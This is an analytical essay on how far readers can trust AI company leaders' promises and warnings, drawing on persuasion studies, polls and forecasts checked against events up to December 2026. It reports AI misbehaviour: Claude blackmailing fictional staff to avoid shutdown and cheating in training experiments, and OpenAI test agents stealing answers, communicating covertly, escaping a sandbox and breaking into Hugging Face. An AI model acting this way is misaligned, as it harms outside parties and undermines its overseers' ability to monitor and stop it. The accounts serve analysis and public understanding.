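The psychologists Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken (1978), in *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change*, described two reasons a listener may distrust a speaker. The listener may suspect a knowledge bias, meaning that the speaker does not know the truth, perhaps because his background has shown him only one side of a matter. Or the listener may suspect a reporting bias, meaning that the speaker knows the truth but is unwilling to tell it, perhaps because his audience would not like it. For example, a heating engineer who has fitted boilers for twenty years may honestly overrate them, while one who works on commission may praise a boiler she would never put in her own house.

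Eagly and her colleagues gave students a speech in which a political candidate attacked a company for polluting a river. Some students learned that the candidate had a business background or was speaking to the company's supporters, so they expected him to defend it. Others learned that he was an environmentalist or was speaking to environmentalists. The students found the speech less biased and more persuasive when it went against their expectations. Their reasoning seems sensible, because a wish to please the audience wouldn't explain why a candidate criticized the company in front of its supporters, and the simplest remaining explanation is that the river is polluted.

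Both suspicions apply to the head of an AI company. He probably chose the work because he believed in it, and he spends his days with others who do, so he may overrate AI without knowing it. He also writes for investors, customers and governments. Coxon accuses executives of reporting bias, claiming that they choose their words "to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. If the company head disclosed his shares, readers could better judge his honesty, but they would learn little about whether he is right.

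### Speaking against one's own interest

People trust a speaker more if he seems to have nothing to gain, as Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* explains. The textbook cites an experiment, published by Elaine Walster and colleagues in 1966, in which participants read an interview with either a criminal or a prosecutor who argued for either stronger or weaker law enforcement. The criminal persuaded almost nobody when he argued for weaker enforcement, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger enforcement.

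*Source Credibility in Social Judgment* (Birnbaum and Stegner, 1979) found that an adviser's bias affected people's judgements more when he was an expert. In its five experiments, participants estimated what used cars were worth after seeing the car's book price, estimates from advisers who had examined it, or both. The advisers varied in how much they knew about cars, and they were friends of the buyer, friends of the seller, or neutral. Birnbaum and Stegner propose that people first correct an estimate for the adviser's bias and then weight it mainly by his expertise.

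To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the book price is $5,000, the adviser says $7,000, and people take off $1,000 if he is the seller's friend. Suppose they also give a mechanic's estimate as much weight as the book price, and a novice's a third as much.

| Adviser | Neutral | Friend of the seller | Lost through friendship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | $5,500 | $5,250 | $250 |
| Mechanic | $6,000 | $5,500 | $500 |

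The mechanic loses more credibility than the novice by being the seller's friend, but he still raises the price twice as far above the book value as a novice who is also the seller's friend. Like the mechanic, the head of an AI company has both expertise and a stake. His stake may reduce his credibility a good deal, but he may still persuade more people than a layman with the same stake would.

Readers may also become less suspicious of a claim over time because they stop connecting it to its source. Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave students articles on several topics, including whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine, and attributed them to a trustworthy or an untrustworthy source. At first the trustworthy sources changed more opinions. Four weeks later that advantage had largely gone, because some people seemed to remember the claim without connecting it to its source. Later researchers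 found this "sleeper effect" unreliable. It appears most dependably when people learn the source only after reading the message. Anyone who opens Altman's website knows at once who the author is, but a person who hears secondhand that superintelligence is "a few thousand days" away may not know who said it.

### Whether a warning is really against the company's interest

A promise of benefits plainly serves the company. By Walster's logic, an author who gives warnings that seem to go against the company's interests should be more believable, including when he later writes optimistically. Losey, for example, trusted Amodei's optimism partly because Amodei had been pessimistic for years.

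Critics answer that warnings can also benefit the company. A system that could end civilisation must be extremely capable, and an investor may take that as a reason to buy shares. A warning can also lead to rules that suit large companies. *Experts don't trust tech CEOs on AI, survey shows* reports some critics' view that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support regulation "as a way to lock out upstart challengers", who would find the requirements harder to meet. If they are right, the head of an AI company who warns of disaster is not speaking against the company's interests.

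The counterargument is that a promise to cure cancer advertises the same power as a warning of catastrophe but frightens nobody, so someone who cared only about sales would have little reason to add the warning. Warnings can also harm the companies by adding to public unease, which politicians can turn into laws the companies do not want. The Blaze's *AI's PR is in the toilet for good reason*, an opinion column, argued that this unease "draws fuel from the people closest to the machine", and cited Musk's and Amodei's own estimates of the chance of disaster.

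How much a company chief risks by giving a warning depends on what the warning asks for. The 2023 extinction statement committed its signers to nothing, so they risked little by signing it. Amodei's 2026 proposal that governments be able to block dangerous models, including Anthropic's, could make his company lose a product. His call for all companies to slow down falls in between, because Anthropic would lose time but so would its rivals.

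### How much a reader can learn from a promise or a warning

An example with invented numbers shows why the cost matters. Of 200 company heads, 100 write what they believe and 100 write whatever helps the company.

| What they do | Sincere | Insincere | Chance that one who does this is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a promise | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Publish a costly warning | 60 | 30 | 67% |
| Publish a warning that also advertises | 60 | 50 | 55% |
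| Publish no warning | 40 | 70 | 36% |

A reader should start by assuming that an author is equally likely to be sincere or insincere. A promise doesn't change these odds, because both kinds of author are equally likely to publish one. Sincere authors are twice as likely as insincere ones to publish a warning that goes against their own interests, so such a warning moves the odds to two to one in favor of sincerity. If the warning also works as advertising, more insincere authors will publish it, and readers learn less from it. The dispute over whether warnings work as advertising is therefore about the number in the third column.

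A more suspicious reader will still be more suspicious after reading a warning. If she thinks only one company head in five is sincere, a costly warning raises her estimate for its author to one in three. A second warning from the same author would add less than the first, since an insincere author who published one would probably publish another for the same reasons. The last row shows that the absence of a warning is also some evidence about sincerity, although an author may have many reasons for omitting one from a particular essay.

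These odds concern only honesty. Amodei's warnings are some evidence that he will say things his investors may dislike, but they do not show that he judges AI correctly. Someone who overrates the technology will tend to overrate both its benefits and its dangers, so warnings like these are much stronger evidence against reporting bias than against knowledge bias.

A vested interest also does not make a good argument worse. It should matter most when readers have only the author's word for a claim. Readers can check what Amodei writes about clinical trials without trusting him, but they cannot check the basis for Altman's confidence about superintelligence in the same way if it comes from what he has seen inside OpenAI. Losey gave that inside knowledge as a reason to take Altman seriously.

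### What Americans say about trust

Polls suggest that most Americans are already suspicious. Anthropic (2026), which has an interest in the answer, commissioned the largest survey, in which YouGov questioned nearly 52,000 people. The published result was unflattering to the AI industry. The Pew Research Center asked about companies in a survey described in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), and about their leaders in one reported in *Key finding* (Ludwig, 2026). CNBC and Generation Lab asked young adults about nine executives by name. *Young People Hate AI CEOs* (Wilkins, 2026) gives the question, and TechSpot lists most of the scores.

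| Survey | People asked | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November to December 2025 | 51,993, aged 16 and over | Whom they trust to make decisions about how AI is developed and used | AI companies 15%, independent experts 43% |
| Pew, February 2026 | 5,119 adults | How confident they are in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% had little or no confidence |
| CNBC, August 2026 | Over 1,000, aged 18 to 34 | "Who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" | Nadella 35%, Altman 31%, Zuckerberg 29%, Amodei 24% |
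| Pew, November 2026 | 1,754 adults | How confident they are that technology company leaders will act in the public's best interests | 33% had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence |

Part of this distrust has little to do with AI. According to *One in three Americans has confidence in tech company leaders, Pew finds* (2026), only 4% of adults had a great deal of confidence in technology leaders. But overall confidence in elected officials was about as low, at 32%, and business leaders reached only 38%, compared with 75% for the military. In Anthropic's survey, the federal government scored only five points higher than AI companies. The 28-point gap between AI companies and independent experts is consistent with people trusting speakers less when they have a stake, but the two groups differ in other ways too.

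The overall result of Pew's question about companies did not change between 2024 and 2026, but the share with little or no confidence rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats and fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans. Axios (2026) reported a similar split in its annual reputation poll with Harris, where the gap between Republicans' and Democrats' scores for OpenAI grew from 1 point to 12 in two years. OpenAI's financial interest is the same whoever is judging it, so people's judgments must depend on other things too.

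The public may also be suspicious of AI scientists who do not run companies. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compared American views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. Respondents viewed AI scientists most negatively, mainly because they doubted the scientists' prudence, which is a separate matter from honesty.

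### Amodei's low score

Amodei's warnings do not seem to have made him one of the most trusted executives in the CNBC poll, where he came seven points behind Altman. Peter Thiel of the data company Palantir and its chief executive, Alex Karp, scored even lower, at 21% and 19%.

Amodei's score is weak evidence against the value of warnings, because many respondents may not have known who he was. The published percentages of respondents who trust and distrust Altman, Zuckerberg and others add up to 100%, so respondents apparently could not say they had no opinion. In a Caltech survey of registered voters, at least 92% had heard of each of the five biggest technology companies, but fewer knew the newer AI companies. Anthropic does much better when people judge it as a well-known brand, ranking 15th of 100 in the Axios Harris poll.

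Two-thirds of Americans had an unfavourable view of Zuckerberg in February 2025, five months before his letter (Sakla, 2025, *How Americans view Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg*). Many people must have already disliked him when they began reading the letter or a news story about it.

Amodei attributes the distrust to suspicion about motives. Common Dreams quoted him as saying in August 2026 that Americans "always suspect that we are cooking up some new way to screw them over". Another essay about cures might not remove that suspicion, which is similar to the worry about propaganda he expressed in 2024.

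### Believing the promise without trusting the person

People can distrust a company and still expect its product to work. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about 1,300 American adults what effect AI would have over the next ten years on various parts of life, several of which the essays also make promises about.

| Subject | Expect a positive effect | Expect a negative effect |
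|---|---|---|
| Medical research and discoveries | 57% | 16% |
| Education and skills | 29% | 40% |
| Government services | 24% | 31% |
| The economy | 19% | 38% |
| Mental health | 17% | 48% |
| The environment | 15% | 48% |

The center asked about education and the environment in the summer, using a second sample, and asked the other questions in February and March. It did not mention who was making the promises. Even so, respondents did not seem to reject everything the industry tells them. They accepted the medical promise, for which Amodei argues at greatest length, but doubted the economic one. They were pessimistic about mental health, although Amodei devotes much of a chapter to curing mental illness, perhaps because they were thinking of chatbots and phones rather than new treatments.

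Anthropic's respondents also ranked curing diseases first among 17 hopes, with 48% putting it in their top three. This measures what people want rather than what they expect, but it helps explain why an essay about medicine could appeal to people who would never let its author decide how AI is used.

### Experiments that changed the messenger

A poll cannot show whether a speaker's stake changes what people believe, because people who distrust AI companies may also doubt AI for other reasons. Researchers can test this by giving everyone the same message and changing only who delivers it.

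Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested a fairly close question in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a text about AI's benefits for the environment, a text about its environmental costs, or nothing. Each text came from either a scientist or a journalist. On a scale from −100 to 100, the positive text raised people's view of AI's effect on the environment by about 21 points, and the negative text lowered it by about 29. Whether the text came from a scientist or a journalist clearly affected only one of the many outcomes, a preference for refrigerators with AI.

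The positive text also raised support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15 points, and made people 8 points more willing to pay for an AI chatbot, though it was mainly about energy use in buildings. It lowered support for regulating AI companies by about 4 points, which could be due to chance. These results give a little support to the false-reassurance reading and rather more to the marketing reading. However, neither messenger was selling AI, so the experiment could not show how readers respond to someone who is.

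*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects (2025)* describes an experiment in which 1,601 people read arguments for public policies. The researchers told some that an expert AI model had written the text and others that a human policy expert had, and did not name an author to the rest. The labels made no reliable difference to how much people changed their minds. Here too, the messengers had no obvious financial stake.

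The only test that cited AI company leaders was much less rigorous. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who used dials to register their reactions to messages about AI. The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The second script replaced the three names with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. It was much more persuasive, and warnings of future dangers no longer seemed like scaremongering.

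An event seems to have convinced people when the word of three company heads had not. But Engagious also changed other parts of the script, including an admission that the risks sound like science fiction. Focus groups are also too small to measure effects on the public. The firm also tried an optimistic script. Participants disbelieved many of its claims about health, longevity, food and the economy, and did not see AI as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children.

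### An experiment on the essays themselves

No known study has given readers one of the abundance essays and varied what they knew about its author's stake. Such a study would not be difficult. Researchers could take a hopeful passage and a warning passage from Amodei's two long essays, cut them to the same length and remove the references to Anthropic. They would tell half the readers of each passage that the author runs a company that sells AI, and the other half that he is a scientist with no financial interest in it. Afterwards, they would tell all the readers the truth.

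The questions should separate the two kinds of bias by asking whether the author knows his subject and whether he is saying what he really thinks. Readers would then say how likely they think the benefits and dangers are, and how much safety testing they want before companies release a more powerful system. A second questionnaire four weeks later could show whether their suspicion had faded.

The main question is whether the stake reduces the promise's credibility more than the warning's. The researchers would need nearly 800 people in each of the four groups, or about 3,100 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a modest difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the two effects. If only the promise lost credibility, readers would be treating the heads of AI companies much as Walster's participants treated the criminal. If the warning lost as much credibility as the promise, readers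 would be hearing it as another sales pitch.

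## Have the promises come true so far?

By December 2026, some of the dates in the essays had arrived, so readers who suspected hype could compare the forecasts with what AI had done. An author's stake matters less when readers can make that comparison. The table separates claims about what AI can do, how it improves people's lives, and how calm the change will be.

| Kind | Claim | Date given | State in December 2026 |
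|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Agents do "real cognitive work" (Altman) | 2025 | True, but he wrote this in June 2025 |
| Capability | Systems "figure out novel insights" (Altman) | "Likely" 2026 | True in mathematics |
| Capability | Robots do tasks in the real world (Altman) | 2027, "may" | Not yet due |
| Capability | Superintelligence (Altman) | "Possible" in a few thousand days | Not yet due |
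| Capability | Powerful AI (Amodei) | 2026 at the earliest | Partly here |
| Benefit | 50 to 100 years of biology in 5 to 10 (Amodei) | Counted from powerful AI | Not yet due |
| Benefit | The world gets "so much richer so quickly" (Altman) | None | No large effect on GDP |
| Smoothness | Living through it feels "manageable" (Altman) | None | Mostly, with a serious breach in July 2026 |
| Smoothness | "Whole classes of jobs" go, and people adapt (Altman) | None | No large effect on employment |

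### Altman's dated forecasts

Altman's line about agents was hardly a forecast, because he published it halfway through 2025. His January suggestion that agents might join the workforce that year was riskier. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous scorecard, marks that forecast as missed. Both verdicts can be right, since an agent can do real cognitive work without changing what most companies produce.

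His forecast for 2026 came true within months. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) dates the first success on a fairly famous problem to May, when an OpenAI model resolved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In October its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced that result along with a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which computer scientists had widely assumed in arguing that other problems were hard.

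On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. The proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had confirmed four things:

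1. The formal statement in Lean's mathematical library correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people found on their own machines.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement.
4. Several checking programs, some written independently in other languages, accept the proof.

Altman's forecast holds up even if an insight has to be something people can understand. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported in October that human experts had unpacked an AI proof of a weaker version of the Riemann Hypothesis, with implications that one mathematician called "staggering". The claimed proof of the full hypothesis may not meet that standard yet. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026),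 and mathematicians expect to spend years extracting the ideas. OpenAI described its own October manuscripts as "a form of raw research data".

The systems also needed very different amounts of help. Alpöge guided Claude for months, while Torres notes that most of the hundreds of results OpenAI released in early October each came from a single prompt. Altman's prediction was easy to meet because it named no field or level of importance. One small new lemma would have been enough, and the results went far beyond that.

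His forecast for robots is even less specific. Factory robots have done tasks in the real world for decades, so he presumably meant robots that can handle many kinds of work, but he didn't write that.

Altman's prediction about superintelligence has the widest window. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*, illustrated the range with 2,000 and 5,000 days. Counted from the date Altman published the prediction, those periods end in March 2030 and June 2038. About 800 days had passed by early December 2026.

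### Company leaders compared with other forecasters

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with the results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that the public had expected far too little progress, as had superforecasters, the people with the best records on geopolitical questions. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. He found company leaders a little too optimistic, though a reader who took their "in six months" to mean six to 18 months would have predicted well.

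Mathematics surprised people most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve something like a Millennium problem in about 2054. Todd had put the chance of AI doing so by the end of 2027 at 7%. Even after the Navier-Stokes problem was solved, few expected the Riemann hypothesis to be resolved so soon. Williams reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem in 2026, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2050.

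Todd chose which forecasts to score, and he had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so the result also supports his own view. Other forecasters did better than his title suggests. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for the end of 2025 on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. On simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%.

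These comparisons weaken the claim that company leaders exaggerate how fast AI is improving. But when leaders forecast their own products, they see models before the public does, and they help decide how much to spend on the next ones, so their forecasts are partly plans. Neither advantage helps them much in predicting when medicine will end Alzheimer's disease.

### Powerful AI, property by property

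Amodei's definition of powerful AI has six parts, which makes it easier to check than "superintelligence".

| Property | Evidence by December 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields | Unsolved theorems, difficult code, forecasting | In some fields |
| Uses a remote worker's channels better than the best humans | Agents use the internet, write software and direct other programs | It has the channels, but its skill is uneven |
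| Works alone for hours, days or weeks, and asks when unsure | 80% success on three-hour tasks by April | For hours, yes; for weeks, much less clear |
| Controls robots and laboratory equipment | An agent that can use a computer can send commands to connected machines | In principle |
| Runs in millions of fast copies | Hundreds of millions of people already used ChatGPT in 2025 | Probably, though perhaps not for the strongest models |
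| Copies work separately or together | OpenAI's agents organised themselves during a test | Yes, even when nobody asked them to |

The figure for three-hour tasks comes from METR, a group that tests AI models. METR measures how long tasks take a skilled person, then finds the task length at which an AI succeeds 80% of the time. Most forecasters had expected three hours by the end of 2026. Todd had predicted about six and thought his forecast was on track. The measure provides little evidence about whether an agent would stop and ask for clarification, which Amodei also requires.

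The first property is the hardest to judge. Williams warns that the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding, and that the same models might struggle to plan a wedding. Forecasting provides some evidence against this view. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions about future events. Most of these are specialised systems, but it puts general models only about six months behind them. But forecasting resembles mathematics in that each answer eventually turns out right or wrong, while in much of biology it is often unclear what an experiment has shown.

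Amodei wrote only that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", so he will not have been wrong if it arrives in 2030. In January 2026, he cited that forecast in *The Adolescence of Technology* and wrote that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away", which moved the earliest date from 2026 to 2027. A one-year delay is small for such a large claim, and it fits Todd's finding that company leaders tend to predict dates that are slightly too early.

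### The clock for biology

Cancer has not disappeared, but that doesn't yet count against Amodei's prediction, because the 5 to 10 years he gave start only when powerful AI arrives. He wrote that on an aggressive timeline the world might reach his list of cures 7 to 12 years after the essay, between late 2031 and late 2036.

The AI-designed drugs already in trials don't test Amodei's forecast either, because chemists designed them with earlier, weaker systems. A success would show that those systems were useful, but a failure wouldn't show what powerful AI could do. Amodei also expects much more than faster drug design. He wants AI to act as a "virtual biologist" that chooses experiments, directs people and laboratory robots, and invents new methods.

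Amodei thinks that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of progress in biology, and that powerful AI should raise that rate at least tenfold. If he is right, biologists should make perhaps ten such discoveries a year soon after powerful AI arrives. This prediction can be tested well before most of the cures are due, because he allows about a year to take a very effective drug through testing and approval and expects researchers to need a few attempts.

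Volunteers checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a day, without having to grow cells or wait for patients to recover. Amodei himself says that intelligence helps most where the physical world and missing data don't hold it back, so one would expect mathematics to change before medicine. How fast mathematics changed is therefore weak evidence about how fast medicine will change.

Some of his numbers also go further than the trends he cites. Cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year. Over 50 to 100 years, that rate would reduce them by 64% to 87%, which fits his phrase "elimination of most cancer". But he then suggests reductions of 95% or more, which would take nearly 150 years at the same rate. He may expect better drugs to speed up the decline, since he hopes for treatments that catch tumours very early, but then the past trend is not evidence for the figure.

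The same is true of his "dream scenario" for poor countries, in which sub-Saharan Africa grows by 20% a year and reaches China's income per person in "5-10 years". At that rate, income per person of $2,000 would reach about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. China's was about $13,000 when he wrote. Sub-Saharan Africa would therefore need slightly more than ten years, and longer after allowing for population growth, because his 20% refers to the whole economy.

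### Productivity and incomes

AI has affected the overall economy much less than it has affected mathematics. Todd found no large effects on GDP or employment by October 2026, as he and most forecasters had expected. Workers used AI for 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, compared with a typical forecast of 4%.

A rough calculation shows how these figures can be consistent with AI systems being very capable. If AI doubles people's speed on 5.7% of their work and changes nothing else, they save about 2.9% of their time and total output rises by about 3%. If AI triples their speed on that work, output rises by only about 4%, because the other 94% takes as long as before. To make the world much richer, AI would have to spread to far more tasks or create something new, such as the cures Amodei expects.

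Altman wrote in 2025 that scientists already reported being two or three times more productive. Even if they are right, scientists are a small part of the workforce, and finishing papers faster does not immediately raise anyone's income. By July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of about $100 billion, more than superforecasters had expected them to reach by the end of the year. This revenue shows that customers value the technology, but it equals only about a third of one percent of the American economy.

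Altman associated the new wealth with the 2030s but gave no date, so the slow start does not refute him. Still, people who hoped for abundance by now have mostly seen more capable AI.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, explained that the models were trying to cheat on a test by stealing the answers. In the test, ExploitGym, an AI tries to turn each of 898 known flaws in real software into a working attack.

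OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one for internal research, which did most of the damage. OpenAI had turned off certain safeguards to measure what the models could really do, and it ran them in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet. In its technical report, OpenAI describes how this failed:

1. In May, agents began to use Artifactory, an internal store for software packages, to communicate with one another.
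2. In early July, agents compromised Artifactory and caused an outage.
3. Agents then exploited another flaw in it, which nobody had known about, and reached the internet.
4. They used login details that outside parties had left exposed, and broke into Hugging Face. They also attacked OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI came forward five days later. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the preceding weeks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents' message board reappeared after being wiped.

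The breach differs from the danger Altman had described, in which a small misalignment is spread across hundreds of millions of users. These agents had no users, and they caused harm because of how far they would go to complete a task. OpenAI says its product safeguards would have identified the behaviour as unsafe. That should reassure customers, but a company runs its strongest models in its laboratory first, and this laboratory test ran with some safeguards turned off.

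Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group was less alarmed. He pointed out that the models were still pursuing a task people had given them and that OpenAI could shut them down, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. On that view the episode was "manageable", as Altman had promised, but partly because these models did not try to keep running. OpenAI's vigilance deserves less of the credit, since it had not noticed in time that the models were talking to each other.

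Altman ended his essay by hoping that the world would pass through superintelligence "uneventfully". In an interview published the weekend after OpenAI's disclosure, he said, "We are now, like, in the singularity," and predicted that it would be "hugely positive". Daily life stayed normal for most people. The lack of a large effect on jobs also supports his description so far, although a national total can miss serious losses in a few occupations, and he expected some "very hard parts".

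### Why the same proof encouraged optimists and pessimists

Alpöge's proof alarmed Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that superintelligence could kill everyone. He called the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", according to Williams, and compared the announcement to a private company revealing a huge stock of enriched uranium. Someone who shares Amodei's hopes could see the same proof as a sign that the cures are getting closer.

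Both reactions make sense, because cures and catastrophe each depend on very capable AI. If Altman and Yudkowsky both expect AI to become that capable, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis can't show which of them is right about what follows. It is mainly evidence against the view that AI would stall. Someone deciding between hope and fear needs different evidence, such as whether a new drug works in patients or whether agents stay within limits when breaking them would help them finish a task.

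In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turns the solar system into computing equipment to do so. A mathematician who worked with an AI for months has since proved it without any such disaster. But the agents in the July test did, on a tiny scale, what Bostrom feared, taking something that did not belong to them because it would help with the task.

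### Claims that cannot fail

Several of the essays' claims are consistent with almost any outcome. Altman wrote that superintelligence might arrive in a "few thousand days" but added that it "may take longer". He also wrote that the 2030s will be like today in some ways and wildly different in others. "Gentle" and "manageable" have no measure attached, and Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that, on Altman's gradual account, people could treat each new capability as another sign that the transformation has begun. Altman says "intelligence too cheap to meter" is "well within grasp" but gives neither a price nor a date.

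An author should get no credit when a vague claim seems to come true, although vagueness is reasonable on a subject this uncertain and better than false precision. Altman deserves some credit for predicting "novel insights", because that prediction could have failed in 2026, but none for saying that people will adapt to "almost anything".

Amodei's forecast for biology is more precise, since it gives a quantity and a length of time and lacks only a fixed starting date. If the cures have not come by 2037, he could answer that AI met his definition later than people thought, and the six properties are loose enough to allow that argument. He could prevent this dispute by stating in advance when he thinks the period begins.

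## What the essays showed about company priorities

Amodei, Altman and Zuckerberg can each decide much of what their companies do in the next year, but not when cancer will become rare. Their essays should therefore be a better guide to the companies' conduct than to the future of medicine. Each man wrote at least one sentence about what he would put first, and by December 2026 readers could compare it with at least sixteen months of his company's behaviour.

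### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it and is not bound by it. For example, a heating engineer can call her boilers reliable whether or not they are. Cheap talk is still useful when both sides want the same thing, as when she tells a customer which day she will come, but it is much less useful when she wants to make a sale.

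A costly signal is an act that would make an insincere person lose more than a sincere one. If an engineer promises free repairs on a boiler for ten years, she loses little if it rarely breaks and a lot if it breaks every winter. Repainting her van is expensive, but it is not a costly signal because it costs an honest engineer as much as a dishonest one. The customer learns nothing about the boiler from it.

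Publishing an essay requires little sacrifice from a company. Better evidence of its priorities is whether it gives up sales, delays products and lets outsiders check its work.

### Amodei's promise to keep talking about risk

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, his essay on AI's benefits, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would "probably continue, overall, to talk a lot about risks". He did so in 2026, publishing four essays that dealt mainly with AI's dangers and how to govern it. The first, *The Adolescence of Technology*, appeared in January and was about 20,000 words long, roughly a third longer than the essay on benefits.

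Amodei set three rules for discussing danger. People should avoid "doomerism", by which he meant treating catastrophe as inevitable or thinking about it in a quasi-religious way. They should admit they may be wrong. And governments should intervene as narrowly as they can, because regulation often backfires. He then asked readers to imagine advising a head of state in about 2027, when a country suddenly appears whose 50 million people are each more capable than any Nobel laureate. He sorted the adviser's worries into five groups.

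| Group of risks | What could go wrong | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | AI systems develop goals or personalities that nobody intended and act against people | Train a stable character, study what happens inside models, monitor them, require companies to disclose problems |
| Misuse for destruction | Someone with a grudge and little training gets expert help with a biological weapon | Filters on dangerous answers, checks on orders for synthetic genes, better vaccines and protective equipment |
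| Misuse for seizing power | A government or company uses drones, surveillance and propaganda to take lasting control | Deny China advanced chips, arm democracies but set limits on them, watch AI companies closely |
| Economic disruption | Many people lose their work while a few become enormously rich | Better data on jobs, redeployment instead of layoffs, philanthropy, progressive taxes |
| Indirect effects | Biology changes too fast, people become dependent on AI, or they lose their sense of purpose | Use trustworthy AI to foresee the problems |

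The first two groups fill the largest gaps in his earlier essay, which contained almost nothing about unaligned AI or engineered pathogens. On autonomy, he rejects both the view that AI systems will simply do what their makers train them to do and the view that training will inevitably make them seek power. He thinks being intelligent, persistent and hard to control is enough to make the systems a risk, since some of their unpredictable behaviour may then be destructive.

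Amodei's evidence includes embarrassing results from Anthropic's own experiments. In one, researchers told Claude that they were going to shut it down, and it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown. In another, they told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. After it cheated, it began to behave destructively in other ways, as though it had concluded that it was a bad person. The researchers solved this by telling Claude that it should cheat whenever it could because that would help them understand the tasks. Amodei uses this example to show how hard it is to predict the effects of training.

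He reported that Anthropic's tests in mid-2025 suggested its models might already double or triple a user's chance of success in several areas relevant to biological weapons. He also cited an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers of synthetic genes filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu.

Critics disagreed about what the essay revealed. Quartz read it partly as a "positioning statement", in which Amodei described a gold rush he was helping to lead and presented Anthropic as the one company worrying aloud. Some people more pessimistic than Amodei thought he had treated them unfairly. A commenter on *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a reply to the essay, objected to his claim that they merely assume an AI would single-mindedly pursue one goal, calling that view "a carefully argued conclusion".

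Amodei also set an unusually specific goal. He thought Anthropic could train Claude during 2026 so that it "almost never goes against the spirit of its constitution", the document that sets out how Claude should behave. By September, he acknowledged that Anthropic had had incidents similar to OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, though less severe. A few incidents among a vast number of conversations may be consistent with "almost never", but he had not said how to measure it.

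### From "untenable" to a call to slow down

In January, Amodei called the idea of substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company stopped, others would build powerful AI nearly as quickly, and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue. He saw room only for a "slight moderation", in which democracies could keep chips from their rivals and use part of the resulting lead to work on safety.

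Eight months after his January essay, Amodei asked companies to slow down, so a reader who had relied on the essay would have made the wrong prediction. But he had allowed for changing his mind, writing that much stronger action might become justified if there were stronger evidence of imminent and concrete danger. He thought the events of summer 2026 were such evidence. In the Hugging Face breach, some of OpenAI's agents had sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

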